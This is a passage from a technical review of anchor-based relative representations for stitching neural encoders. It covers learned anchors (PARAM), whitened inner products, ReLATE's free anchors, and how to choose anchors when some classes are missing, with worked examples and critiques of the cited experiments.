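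Later work on wireless communication kept the idea. *Over-the-Air Semantic Alignment via Dual Stacked Intelligent Metasurfaces* (2026) describes a method in which each end builds a matrix F from its own anchors and normalises it so that FᵀF is the identity. This requires at least as many independent anchors as coordinates. Every singular value of F is then 1, so transposing F inverts it, and that step avoids the instability of a badly conditioned anchor matrix. But the normalisation also amplifies directions that are only weakly represented in the anchors, along with any errors in those directions, so accurate anchors still matter. The improved version of the method uses prototypes.

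The case for prototypes assumes that similar inputs form compact clusters. Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *SEMASIA*, looked for such clusters in the latent space of a large vision model. Flowers from two datasets shared a region, as did large mammals from three. They illustrate this with two-dimensional t-SNE plots, which tend to make clusters look tighter than they are. Their main contribution is a collection of latent vectors from 1,697 pretrained vision models on eight image datasets, with an identifier that links the same image across models. Researchers could use it to compare prototypes with selected anchors over thousands of encoder pairs without running the encoders.

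### Learning the weights of the average

A prototype anchor weights five inputs equally and leaves out the rest. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, by Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, instead learns the weights by optimisation. The method is called PARAM, and the paper combines it with a new similarity measure.

Every encoder first encodes the same support set of n inputs. If the rows of X are one encoder's vectors for them, its anchors are the rows of

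A = PX,

where P has a row for each anchor and a column for each support input. The entries of P are non-negative and each row sums to one. All encoders share the same P, while each has its own X.

The anchors described so far are special cases of this formula. A row of P with a single 1 selects one input, and a row with five entries of 0.2 gives a prototype. In this report's two-dimensional example, applying the row (0.5, 0.5) to the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the anchor (0.5, 0.5) in space 1. In space 2, which is rotated by 90 degrees and doubled, the same row gives (−1, 1), which is the space 1 anchor rotated and doubled.

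Each row of P must sum to one, so that shifting a whole latent space shifts its anchors by the same amount. The weights must be non-negative, so that no anchor can be more extreme than all the support inputs. Because P refers to inputs rather than coordinates, an encoder that played no part in training can use P just by encoding the support set.

Svendsen and colleagues argue that averaging makes the anchors less noisy. If the errors are independent, equal weights on n inputs reduce the standard deviation of the error by a factor of √n. The reduction is largest with equal weights on the entire support set, but no useful P can reach that limit because every anchor would be identical. For unequal weights, the standard deviation is multiplied by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An anchor with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has 62% of the standard deviation of a single input, compared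 with 58% for three equal weights. As with prototypes, the reduction helps only if the averaged inputs have something in common.

### The whitened inner product

The paper's other change replaces cosine similarity with the whitened inner product. If μ is the mean of an encoder's vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, the similarity between an input x and an anchor a is

s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

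Subtracting μ removes any shift, and Σ⁻¹ evens out the spread of the data in all directions. Now suppose a second space comes from the first by y = Mx + t, where M is any invertible matrix. Its anchors are b = Ma + t, its mean is Mμ + t and its covariance is MΣMᵀ. The similarity in the second space is therefore

(M(x − μ))ᵀ (MΣMᵀ)⁻¹ (M(a − μ))
= (x − μ)ᵀ Mᵀ(Mᵀ)⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ M⁻¹M (a − μ) = s(x, a).

This guarantee is much stronger than that of cosine similarity, which is unchanged only by rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. Strictly, it covers only encoders with the same number of coordinates, because no invertible matrix connects a space of 384 coordinates with one of 768. It also requires the estimates of μ and Σ for both encoders to come from matching data. If one network's estimates came mostly from photographs of animals and the other's mostly from photographs of vehicles, their whitening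 would differ even if the networks were identical.

In practice the estimated covariance is unreliable in directions where the data barely vary, and dividing by a tiny variance magnifies noise. Svendsen and colleagues therefore use shrinkage, which replaces Σ with

(1 − λ)Σ + λvI,

where v is the average variance per coordinate and λ is 0.15. (They also add a negligible constant.) Shrinkage breaks the exact guarantee. The table shows how much, using the input (0.6, 0.8) and the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1), in a space whose data have zero mean and a variance of 1 in every direction. The second space stretches the first axis by two and then shifts everything by (1, 1).

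| Similarity measure | Original space | Stretched and shifted space |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.93, 0.91) |
| Whitened inner product, no shrinkage | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Whitened inner product, λ = 0.15 | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.64, 0.65) |

Cosine similarity ranks the wrong anchor as closer. The whitened product with shrinkage narrowly keeps the right order. Svendsen and colleagues write that shrinkage can "slightly break exact invariance", but for a stretch this large the break is more than slight.

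Two earlier proposals are similar. DTU Compute's *Enhancing Relative Representations using Custom Weighted Mahalanobis Distance* (2025) outlines a project to replace cosine with a Mahalanobis distance, which also divides by the covariance. García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations*, standardise each coordinate to zero mean and unit variance before taking the cosine. They have good reason to expect uneven stretching, because in a network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, doubling everything that enters a unit and halving everything that leaves it does not change any output. Two equally good networks can therefore scale the same feature differently.

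García-Castellanos and colleagues prove that their version is unaffected by shifting, reordering, or unevenly scaling the coordinates. Unlike plain cosine similarity, it is not exactly invariant to rotation. They argue that this matters little in high dimensions, because rotating a random vector has nearly the same effect as reordering its entries, with a relative error of order ln d/√d. For 768 coordinates, ln d/√d is 0.24, so the error need not be small. The reordering that approximates a rotation also depends on the vector, while the proof requires the same reordering for inputs and anchors. Still, their version improved stitching between languages in an experiment that also fine-tuned the encoders. Full whitening avoids the trade-off because it accounts for both rotation and stretching.

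### What the optimiser minimises

PARAM starts from a matrix of unconstrained numbers and applies a softmax to each row, giving positive weights that sum to one. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce a weighted sum of four losses. Below, x and a₁, ..., aₖ are whitened vectors, with the mean subtracted and the variance made equal in all directions.

The coverage loss is a smooth version of the k-means objective. Each input belongs partly to every anchor, in proportion to exp(−‖x − aᵣ‖²/τ), and the loss is the average squared distance from inputs to anchors, weighted by these shares and divided by d. Ordinary k-means assigns each input to one centre, so assignments change abruptly and gradient descent can't adjust them gradually. As in k-means, minimising this loss tends to place more anchors in regions with many inputs.

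The orthogonality loss is the average squared cosine similarity between different anchors. It is 0.92 for the nearly parallel anchors (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), and zero for perpendicular anchors. Minimising it penalises redundant anchors and so raises the effective rank. The loss cannot reach zero when there are more anchors than dimensions, but its minimum is small, about 0.001 for 768 anchors in 384 dimensions.

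The length loss is the average of (‖aᵣ‖ − 1)². The whitened product grows with the length of the anchor, so without this loss a very short anchor would contribute almost nothing and a very long one would outweigh the others. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it would make the loss unnecessary.

A typical whitened vector with d coordinates has a length of about √d before shrinkage, which is 20 for ViT-small and 28 for ViT-base. Averaging n unrelated inputs divides the length by √n, so an anchor with the target length of 1 has to blend several hundred inputs. PARAM's anchors therefore lie much nearer the mean than any real photograph does.

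The contrastive loss is the only one that compares networks. It takes a batch of paired inputs and computes cᵢⱼ, the cosine similarity between the first network's relative representation of input i and the second network's representation of input j. The loss for input i is

−log( exp(cᵢᵢ/0.1) / Σⱼ exp(cᵢⱼ/0.1) ),

averaged over the batch and over both directions. If the true match has a similarity of 0.9 and its only rival has 0.7, the loss is 0.13. If both have 0.9, it is 0.69. A collapsed anchor set therefore scores badly here.

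Svendsen and colleagues call the version with all four losses PARAM Multi and the version without the contrastive loss PARAM Single. Their pseudocode optimises P over all the latent spaces, but according to the text they always left out the encoder under test.

### Results with learned anchors

The main image experiment used the 20 coarse labels of CIFAR-100, 300 anchors and six random seeds. The baseline was random anchors with cosine similarity. When a RexNet encoder was joined to a classifier trained on ViT-small, F1 was 56.7 with the baseline and 78.6 with PARAM Multi. A classifier trained on RexNet's ordinary vectors scored 81.6. The table averages each encoder's scores over the classifiers from the other three.

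| Encoder | Its own vectors and classifier | Random anchors, cosine | PARAM Single | PARAM Multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small | 90.3 | 74.0 | 87.2 | 88.1 |
| RexNet | 81.6 | 54.4 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| ViT-base | 93.2 | 80.3 | 91.4 | 91.8 |
| Hybrid transformer | 91.5 | 79.9 | 89.5 | 89.6 |
| Average | 89.2 | 72.1 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

Stitching with PARAM Multi reduced performance by about 2 points on average, compared with 17 for the baseline. The contrastive loss contributed less than a point of this improvement, so most of the benefit did not require training on pairs of networks.

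The RexNet baseline scores here are nearly the reverse of those in the original experiments by Moschella and colleagues. RexNet originally averaged 77.3 as the encoder and 56.0 as the source of the classifier, but here it averages 54.4 and 75.2. One of the papers may have swapped its labels, although different training could also explain the difference. The average over all twelve pairings does not depend on the labels, and it is similar in the two papers, at 74.5 and 72.1.

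The Amazon reviews task, again with 300 anchors, was to classify reviews in five languages as positive or negative. With a French encoder and an English classifier, F1 was 68.6 for the baseline, 92.0 for PARAM Multi and 93.8 for the French encoder's own vectors. Over all twenty pairings of different languages, F1 averaged 74.3 for the baseline, 86.4 for PARAM Single and 88.5 for PARAM Multi, while the encoders' own vectors averaged 90.7. PARAM's results also varied far less between seeds. For the French and English pairing, the standard deviation was 5.3 with random anchors and 0.2 with PARAM Multi. Svendsen and colleagues do not explain how they paired reviews across languages.

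The gap between the baseline and PARAM was largest for small language models. The researchers generated 3,300 English sentences from templates and took each model's internal vector for the last token. They checked how often the relative representation from one model retrieved the same sentence in another. From GPT-2 to TinyLlama, the right sentence came first 1.7% of the time with the baseline and 95.7% with PARAM. Judging by the percentages, the test set appears to have had 300 sentences, in which case guessing would score 0.33%. Several pairs of models scored no higher than that with the baseline.

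A baseline that performs at chance level is suspicious. Language models' vectors often share a large common component, and sentences made from templates are already alike, so subtracting the mean might have improved the baseline considerably. The whitened product subtracts the mean automatically, but none of the experiments tested cosine similarity on centred vectors, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on whitening or learned anchors.

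The random-anchor baseline also used only 300 paired inputs, whereas PARAM's performance on CIFAR-100 levelled off with a support set of about 5,000 to 10,000. Someone with 5,000 pairs could instead fit a translation map to all of them. PARAM lost 2 points on the coarse labels. Procrustes maps fitted to several hundred pairs lost about 4 on the same labels in experiments by Maiorca and colleagues, which used a different mix of encoders. PARAM may therefore be the better choice, but there is no direct comparison. Its clearer advantage is that one classifier can work with any encoder that has processed the support set. The baselines also left out k-means selection, FPS and prototype anchors.

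Svendsen and colleagues name three limitations of their method. The anchors can only be as varied as the support set, the covariance must be estimated reliably, and the method is not guaranteed to work when the relation between two spaces is strongly curved. Another concern is that they chose settings such as the loss weights by measuring alignment on a subset of encoders that probably overlapped with the test encoders, since each of the four image encoders was used as the test encoder in turn.

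### Separating the anchors from the similarity measure

PARAM changed both the anchors and the similarity measure. To separate the two effects, an ablation tested all four combinations of random or learned anchors with cosine or the whitened product. It used two encoders for training and a third for testing, and varied the number of anchors. The results are again shown as curves.

| | Cosine similarity | Whitened inner product |
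|---|---|---|
| Random anchors | The baseline | Often lower accuracy than the baseline, but better retrieval |
| Learned anchors | About the same accuracy as the baseline | Highest accuracy at every number of anchors |

Neither change improved accuracy much on its own, and whitening with random anchors was often harmful. The gain came from combining the two.

Svendsen and colleagues suggest that random anchors sometimes fall near the origin, where small errors have a large effect. That seems unlikely to be the main cause, because in a whitened space with hundreds of dimensions almost every input lies far from the origin. Another possible explanation is that whitening gives more weight to directions on which the encoders disagree. Suppose two whitened spaces of 768 dimensions match in 100 directions and are unrelated in the rest. A real input varies equally in all of them, so 87% of the variance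 of its product with a random anchor comes from directions where the encoders disagree. Plain cosine, without whitening, gives most weight to the directions of largest variance, which the encoders are more likely to share. Averaging many similar inputs into an anchor would compensate for whitening, because it cancels what is peculiar to each input and keeps what they have in common.

If that is right, prototype anchors combined with the whitened product might achieve most of PARAM's gain without optimisation, since the coverage loss is close to k-means. None of the published comparisons includes this combination, which would be easy to try.

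The researchers also measured how well the relative representations of ViT-small and ViT-base agreed. The error column lists the mean squared difference between the two networks' values, divided by the variance of those values.

| Anchors and similarity | MRR | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Random, cosine | 0.016 | 1.11 |
| PARAM Single | 0.281 | 0.96 |
| PARAM Multi | 0.396 | 0.43 |

Two sets of values with equal means and variances and a correlation of ρ would have an error of 2(1 − ρ). By that formula, the networks' values have a correlation of about 0.79 with PARAM Multi and only 0.52 with PARAM Single. With a ViT-base encoder and a ViT-small classifier, the two versions scored 91.9 and 91.8. The contrastive loss therefore greatly improved agreement on individual inputs but barely changed the classifier's score. It may help more with retrieval than with sorting photographs into 20 classes.

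### Anchors as free vectors

In PARAM, P links the anchors of different networks. *ReLATE* (Kim, Hong and Park, 2026) removes that link. It connects an image encoder to a text encoder using 512 anchors on each side, and each anchor is a vector that training can move anywhere. The anchors start at random, with no correspondence between the two sets. Training on 82,783 captioned photographs then adjusts both sets with a contrastive loss like PARAM's, while both encoders stay frozen. After training, anchor 7 for images, for example, responds to the same things as anchor 7 for text.

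The image encoder outputs a vector for each small patch of a picture, and the text encoder outputs one for each token. ReLATE computes the cosine similarity of every patch or token to an anchor, then averages these similarities with weights proportional to exp(similarity/0.03). If two patches have similarities of 0.5 and 0.4, the first gets 97% of the weight. The average for an anchor that has come to represent dogs therefore depends mostly on the part of a picture that contains a dog, and very little on the background.

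The table compares fixed anchors, which are the encoded photographs and captions themselves, with learned ones. Classification is the average accuracy on five datasets, with class names as the text. Retrieval is the percentage of searches in which the right caption or photograph came first. "Sharpened" means the researchers set negative similarities to zero and raised the others to the eighth power, as in an earlier method called ASIF.

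| Anchors | Number | Averaging over patches and tokens | Classification | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, plain cosine | 512 | Equal | 9.8 | 1.8 |
| Fixed, sharpened | 512 | Equal | 29.0 | 3.9 |
| Fixed, sharpened | 82,783 | Equal | 43.9 | 17.1 |
| Learned, plain cosine | 512 | Equal | 50.0 | 48.3 |
| Learned, plain cosine | 512 | Weighted | 51.2 | 59.2 |

The first two rows use the same anchors but process the similarities differently, and that change alone tripled accuracy. As in PARAM's ablation, anchors can look poor because of the similarity function used with them. Weighted averaging added 11 points to retrieval with learned anchors but lowered the scores of fixed ones.

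The two studies seem to disagree about how much learning the anchors helps. It made little difference for PARAM under cosine similarity but a large one for ReLATE, probably because ReLATE's anchors can be adjusted more freely. With equal averaging, ReLATE scales each patch vector to unit length, averages the vectors, and multiplies the result by a matrix whose rows are the scaled anchors. This multiplication is an ordinary linear layer. Training one for each encoder amounts to fitting a pair of linear maps into a shared space, and such maps can undo a stretch that cosine similarity cannot. PARAM's shared weights prevent the maps from being fitted separately, since adjusting an anchor in one space moves its counterpart in the other. The scores are consistent with this explanation, since the learned anchors with equal averaging reached 48.3 on retrieval, close to the 47.5 that FreezeAlign,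 a method that trains conventional projection layers, reached on the same data.

Adding more trainable layers would not necessarily help. When Kim and colleagues added another one before the anchors, the training loss fell but the validation loss rose, and the classification score dropped from 51.5 to 37.3, though they ran this comparison with only one seed. Increasing the number of anchors from 32 to 512 steadily improved performance on all the tasks.

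The anchors came to correspond between photographs and captions. On COCO, the source of the training data, the same anchor had the strongest response to both the photograph and the caption in 45.5% of matching pairs, compared with 0.9% of mismatched pairs. On Flickr30k, which was not used for training, the figures were 27.9% and 1.2%.

Free anchors are specific to the two encoders they were trained with. With 300 anchors, a new encoder has to process 300 inputs to use selected anchors, 1,500 to use prototypes that each average five inputs, and the whole support set to use PARAM, but it needs no further training. With ReLATE, a new encoder has no anchors until someone trains them on paired data. One could freeze an existing set and fit only the new encoder's anchors to it, which would let old classifiers keep working, but Kim and colleagues trained both sets from scratch for each of the six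 encoder pairs they tested.

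## Choosing anchors when some classes will be missing

Anchors can only come from classes in the data already collected, but a deployed system will also receive inputs from other classes. Suppose two stitched networks share anchors showing horses, dogs and trucks, and then receive a photograph of a zebra. Their relative representations of the photograph may agree, but there is no zebra anchor to ensure that they do.

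### Three ways for a class to be missing

A class can be missing from the anchors, from the classifier's training data, or from one encoder's training data. People easily confuse these cases, but only the first is a problem with the anchors.

If zebras are missing from the anchors, the relative representations can lose whatever sets a zebra apart, or differ between the two networks, even if both encoders represent zebras well and the classifier has an output for them. If zebras are missing from the classifier's training data, the classifier has no output for them, and better anchors will not add one. (Systems that compare a photograph with written class names avoid this limit, because anyone can add a name.) If zebras are missing from one encoder's training data, that encoder may not distinguish them from horses, in which case no choice of anchors can restore the distinction.

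Most stitching experiments leave no class out of the anchors. Moschella and colleagues stitched encoders trained on ImageNet1k and classified CIFAR-100 photographs, using anchors from CIFAR-100. Many CIFAR-100 classes, including some animals and vehicles, also occur in ImageNet1k, so the encoders had already been trained on similar images. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* tested PARAM on a held-out encoder, again with every class available for the anchors.

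Three other studies come closer to the case of missing classes. Crisostomi, Cannistraci and colleagues (2023), in *From Charts to Atlas*, merged the latent spaces of networks trained on different classes. Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation*, fitted a translation map without any images of the classes they later applied it to. *ASIF* (2022) uses anchors to link images to captions, and includes a test on satellite photographs, which its anchors covered poorly.

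| Experiment | Missing from the anchors | Missing from the classifier's training | Missing from an encoder's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moschella and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Nothing | Nothing | The photographs, but not most of what they show |
| Crisostomi and colleagues, some classes shared | The unshared classes | Nothing | Each unshared class, for all encoders but one |
| Crisostomi and colleagues, no classes shared | Nothing | Nothing | Half the classes, for each encoder |
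| Gomez-Villa and colleagues | Earlier classes | Nothing | Earlier classes, in the latest round of training |
| *ASIF*, satellite photographs | Probably almost all satellite photographs | No classifier to train | Probably satellite photographs |

### What the anchors leave undetermined

Suppose the anchors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the third axis records stripes. A zebra has the vector (1, 1, 1) and a horse has (1, 1, −1). Each vector has a length of √3 and a dot product of 1 with both anchors, so both animals have the relative representation (0.58, 0.58), and no classifier can tell them apart from this representation. By the earlier rank argument, two anchors cannot record three directions, and here the missing direction is the one that separates the two classes.

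A translation map fails differently. Suppose the two encoders have identical latent spaces, so the correct map leaves every vector unchanged. An orthogonal map that flips the sign of the third coordinate also sends the anchors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) to themselves, so it fits them perfectly, but it maps every zebra vector to a horse vector.

Orthogonal Procrustes cannot distinguish between them. Here SᵀT is a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and 0, and the zero leaves the sign of the last singular vectors arbitrary, so the answer depends on the software. Ruling out reflections would leave one solution in this example, but not if two directions were missing, because any rotation within their plane would fit. The true relation between two encoders may also include a reflection.

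Ordinary least squares also has many solutions here, and software usually returns the one with the smallest entries, which sends the third axis to zero.

| Map that fits both anchors | Zebra (1, 1, 1) becomes | Horse (1, 1, −1) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct map | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, −1) |
| Reflection | (1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Smallest least-squares map | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

The smallest least-squares map is M = S⁺T, where S⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of S. It sends an input x to (xS⁺)T, which is a weighted sum of the rows of T, the target's anchor vectors. A new class can therefore only come out as a mixture of the old ones, as in the last row. Adding the usual penalty on large weights does not change this.

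Researchers who reconstruct images from brain activity have met the same problem. They train a translator from brain recordings to a network's image features using few paired examples. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, 2025) traces the problem to a standard property of simple multivariate regression and shows that it can limit the reconstruction of images unlike the training images in practice. The paper also introduces a diagnostic that measures the harm without brain recordings. A similar check for stitching would be to project some of the target encoder's zebra vectors onto the span of its anchors and measure what is left over.

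### When anchors from other classes are enough

A missing class may not need its own anchors. Suppose we add a tiger with the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) to the two anchors above. The zebra's similarity to it is 1.4/√3 = 0.81, while the horse's is −0.2/√3 = −0.12, so this one striped anchor is enough to make their relative representations differ. The tiger also determines the translation map, because the reflection would send it to (0.6, 0, −0.8), which does not match its vector in the second space.

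More generally, suppose that a vector x from the missing class is a combination of anchors,

x = c₁a₁ + ... + cₖaₖ,

and that a linear map L relates the two latent spaces. Then Lx = c₁La₁ + ... + cₖLaₖ, so any linear map that is right on the anchors is also right on x. Relative representations with plain cosine similarity need more, since L must also preserve angles. In both cases the relation has to hold for the missing class as well as for the classes that supplied the anchors.

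Simulations in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) support the first condition. When the training targets were clustered, a regression's outputs collapsed into the subspace of the training set. Prediction outside that set became possible as the number of training clusters grew. Adding anchors from the same few classes will therefore probably help less than adding anchors from new classes, unless the extra anchors from the same classes vary in the directions that the missing class uses.

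The second condition is harder to check. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) reports that a single linear layer maps image representations from one vision model to another surprisingly well, even when the models are quite different. But a map that fits well on average can still be poor for one class, especially one that was left out of the fit.

If the relation is only roughly linear, the error depends on where the missing class lies. Suppose each space has one coordinate, x in the first and x + 0.1x² in the second. A straight line fitted through anchors at a and b has an error of 0.1 × |x − a| × |x − b| at x. The table gives this error for a known class at 0.5 and a missing class at 3.

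| Anchors | Error for the known class | Error for the missing class |
|---|---|---|
| At 0 and 1 | 0.025 | 0.6 |
| At 0 and 4 | 0.175 | 0.3 |

With the narrow anchors, the missing class has 24 times the error of the known one. Spreading the anchors halves the error for the missing class but makes the error for the known class seven times larger. So if the relation is curved, covering missing classes increases the error on the inputs users see most often.

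### Networks trained on different classes

Crisostomi and colleagues tested missing classes most directly. They split CIFAR-100 into shared classes, which every network learned, and novel classes, each learned by only one network. In one setup, they trained eight networks, each on 20 shared classes and 10 novel ones. They drew 256 random anchors from the shared classes only, converted every latent space to relative representations, and merged the results into one space. To merge them, they averaged all the networks' representations of each shared-class input and used the single available representation of each novel-class input, which came from the network that had learned its class.

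They used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the merged space with that of a single network trained on all 100 classes. CKA is the cosine similarity between two lists, one for each space, of the dot products between all pairs of inputs after centring. They also trained a classifier on the merged space. The table gives the results for a small convolutional network with 10 novel classes per network.

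| Shared classes | Networks | CKA, shared | CKA, novel | Accuracy, shared | Accuracy, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

CKA was lower for the novel classes in all twenty configurations tested, which also included a pretrained EfficientNet and the Tiny ImageNet photographs. The gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.13 and averaged about 0.08.

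The lack of anchors could explain that, but the shared classes also had two other advantages. Every network had trained on them, and averaging over several networks removed some of their noise. Lost directions are an unlikely explanation too. These networks had 128 coordinates and there were twice as many anchors, so the anchors could in principle record every direction, though perhaps some only weakly.

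Accuracy, however, was higher for classes without anchors than for classes with them in nineteen of the twenty configurations, and equal in the other. The merged space was even more accurate than the single network trained on all the classes, which scored 0.39 in the setting above. Crisostomi and colleagues considered whether networks with fewer classes to learn had learned better features for them. Their tests suggested otherwise, since accuracy on three fixed classes tended to rise when the network trained on more classes.

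They then gave a classifier on the single network's vectors each photograph's task as an extra input, and its accuracy rose to the level reached in the merged space. Each network apparently leaves a recognisable pattern in its vectors. If a classifier can tell which network produced a new vector, only 10 of the 100 classes remain possible. These accuracies are therefore weak evidence about whether a class needs anchors.

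Each novel class also went through only one encoder, so the classifier never had to learn a class from one network's vectors and then recognise it from another's. Stitching requires this, and missing anchors should do the most harm there.

Two more of their experiments help separate the effect of the encoders from that of the anchors. In both, the anchors covered every class and two networks trained on different photographs. In the first, both networks trained on all the classes in uneven proportions, and in the second, each trained on only half the classes. For EfficientNet, CKA with the single network fell from 0.87 in the first experiment to 0.81 in the second on CIFAR-100, and from 0.79 to 0.72 on Tiny ImageNet. For the small network, it stayed at 0.83 on CIFAR-100 and fell from 0.84 to 0.81 on Tiny ImageNet. Leaving classes out of an encoder's training therefore lowered CKA by up to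 0.07 even with complete anchors. This drop is nearly as large as the average gap between shared and novel classes, so missing anchors may account for only a small part of that gap.

### Maps fitted without the old classes

Better evidence comes from continual learning, in which a network learns classes in batches and cannot keep the earlier photographs. It keeps only the mean vector of each old class and assigns a new photograph to the class with the nearest mean. Each round of training changes the encoder, so the stored means become outdated.

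Gomez-Villa and colleagues correct the stored means with a linear map. After each round, they encode the current photographs with both the old and the new encoder, fit the map from the old vectors to the new ones, and apply it to the means. The current photographs are the anchors, and they include none of the old classes. By the tenth batch of CIFAR-100, the map is fitted on photographs of 10 classes and applied to the means of 90 others.

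The table gives accuracy over all classes after ten batches, averaged over five runs. ImageNet100 has 100 of the ImageNet classes. The middle column shows an earlier method that moves each mean by the average shift of the current photographs, giving most weight to those near that mean.

| Dataset | Means left alone | Means shifted | Means mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 45.4 |
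| Tiny ImageNet | 28.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| ImageNet100 | 44.0 | 42.6 | 51.4 |

Maps fitted to other classes also worked for the missing ones. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, they did about as well as keeping 20 photographs of every old class and recomputing the means. They also raised accuracy in 17 of 18 comparisons in which the encoders were trained without labels. More flexible maps did no better. On CIFAR-100, a two-layer network scored 43.7 and a linear layer followed by a ReLU scored 41.2.

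The correction still gave lower accuracy than the true means, which the researchers computed from the old photographs for comparison. They attribute the gap to biases in the current data. One would expect such a gap if the current classes left some directions undetermined.

On Stanford Cars, where every class is a model of car, mapping the means raised final accuracy from 53.4 to 62.9. The gain was about twice that on CIFAR-100, perhaps because the car classes resemble one another more than CIFAR-100's classes do. The comparison is loose because the Stanford Cars experiment used a pretrained vision transformer and a two-layer map.

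All these results come from successive versions of one network, trained with a penalty that limited how much its outputs changed. Even using the old class means without a map worked fairly well, whereas vectors from an independently trained encoder would be useless without translation. The maps also only had to translate class means, and averaging hides errors on individual inputs. These experiments show that a map can extend to classes it was not fitted on, but maps between independent encoders will probably be less accurate.

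Goswami, Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues (2024), in *Resurrecting Old Classes with New Data for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, make artificial stand-ins for the missing classes.

1. Take the current photographs whose vectors from the old encoder lie closest to the old class's mean.
2. Alter their pixels step by step so that the old encoder places them even closer to it.
3. Discard any photograph that is still nearer to another class's mean.
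4. Encode the rest with both encoders, and move the stored mean by the average difference.

The altered photographs don't have to look anything like the class. They improved results by around 9 percentage points on datasets whose classes resemble each other, such as species of birds. The method relies on the new encoder being derived from the old one. Images altered to fool one network often fool others, so the method might also work between independent encoders, but that needs testing.

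Even when unaltered, photographs that the old encoder placed near a missing class's mean tended to lie near that class's true mean in the new space. So if one encoder has a mean for the missing class, choosing anchors near it seems a sensible first step.

*Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) describes each of these methods as either shifting the stored means or passing them through a learned map. A shift is safer when there is little data near the missing class, because it requires estimating fewer numbers, but it cannot represent a rotation or a stretch.

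Tests on unseen domains are less informative about missing classes. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, which learns to translate between text encoders without paired texts. It was trained on NQ, a collection of questions, where translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the true ones. The paper reports that this performance extends to 800 tweets and 8,192 medical records. But a new domain can share most of its topics and vocabulary with the old one. Vec2vec also uses no anchors, so its results do not show which anchors to choose.

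### Comparing the remedies

If the pool has labels, it is easy to take at least one anchor from every known class. This ensures that the known classes are represented, but it helps with a missing class only to the extent that the missing class shares directions with them. One anchor from each of 80 known classes gives a span of at most 80 dimensions. In a 768-dimensional space, a random vector would have only about 10% of its squared length in that span. Real classes overlap far more than random vectors do, but several varied anchors per class are still much better than one.

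Broad anchors from outside the task are a better precaution against classes that nobody can predict, and they are easy to collect for image encoders. In the experiments on reviews, Wikipedia sentences usually made worse anchors than translated reviews, which suggests that broad anchors moderately reduce performance on familiar inputs. For learned anchors, the support set should be just as broad, because PARAM can only average the examples in that set.

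Research on matching brain activity between people gives indirect support. *Hyperalignment* reports that maps fitted to responses to films worked across a variety of experiments. Maps fitted to a limited set of stimuli could be good enough for the same experiment but generalised poorly to others. Brain recordings are much noisier than a network's vectors, so the effect may not be the same size in networks.

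The most striking result comes from adding anchors after the new class appears. *ASIF* starts with 1.6 million captioned images as anchors. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph with the anchor images and each class name with the anchor captions, which gives a list of similarities for the photograph and one for each class name. It keeps the 800 largest values in each list, raises them to the eighth power, and picks the class whose list best matches the photograph's. Adding 100 image–text pairs from EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs in 10 classes, raised accuracy on that set from 29.4% to 82.2%.

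The few new pairs can matter among 1.6 million because similarities are raised to the eighth power. A similarity of 0.9 then counts 110 times as much as one of 0.5, so the new anchors can easily outweigh the old ones for a satellite photograph. Ordinary relative representations don't weight similarities this way. EuroSAT also has class labels rather than captions, so the text in the new pairs was presumably based on the labels. If so, the new pairs acted as about ten labelled examples per class, and part of the gain came from learning the classes rather than from linking the encoders better.

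How much work it takes to add anchors later depends on the method. ASIF needs no training, so it can use new pairs immediately. A translation map has to be refitted, but the classifier can stay the same. If the old anchors left a direction undetermined, even a single accurate pair can determine it, as the tiger did. With relative representations, every classifier has to be retrained.

For a translation map, it seems reasonable to start with anchors from the known classes and add pairs when a new class appears. Relative representations are harder to change later, so it makes more sense to include a broad set of anchors from the beginning.

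### An experiment that would compare selection methods

No published study appears to have compared ways of selecting anchors when some classes are left out of them, though one may exist in a neighbouring field under another name. Crisostomi and colleagues used random anchors throughout. FPS might do better than k-means, because unusual inputs are more likely to cover directions that typical ones lack, but this is only a guess, and any advantage could disappear once there are enough anchors to span the space.

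CIFAR-100 would suit such an experiment, because its 100 fine classes form 20 groups of five. One version would hold out one class from every group, so that each missing class has similar classes among the anchors. Another would hold out four whole groups. Both versions leave out 20 classes at a time, so five rotations would hold out every class once.

For each rotation, researchers would choose anchors from the other 80 classes using uniform, class-balanced, k-means and FPS selection, and add a set of broad anchors from another dataset. They would train a classifier on ViT-base's relative representations of all 100 classes, so that only the anchors lack the missing classes, and then stitch it to ViT-small. They would vary the number of anchors from 100 to 1,500, which goes from fewer than either encoder has coordinates to more than either has.

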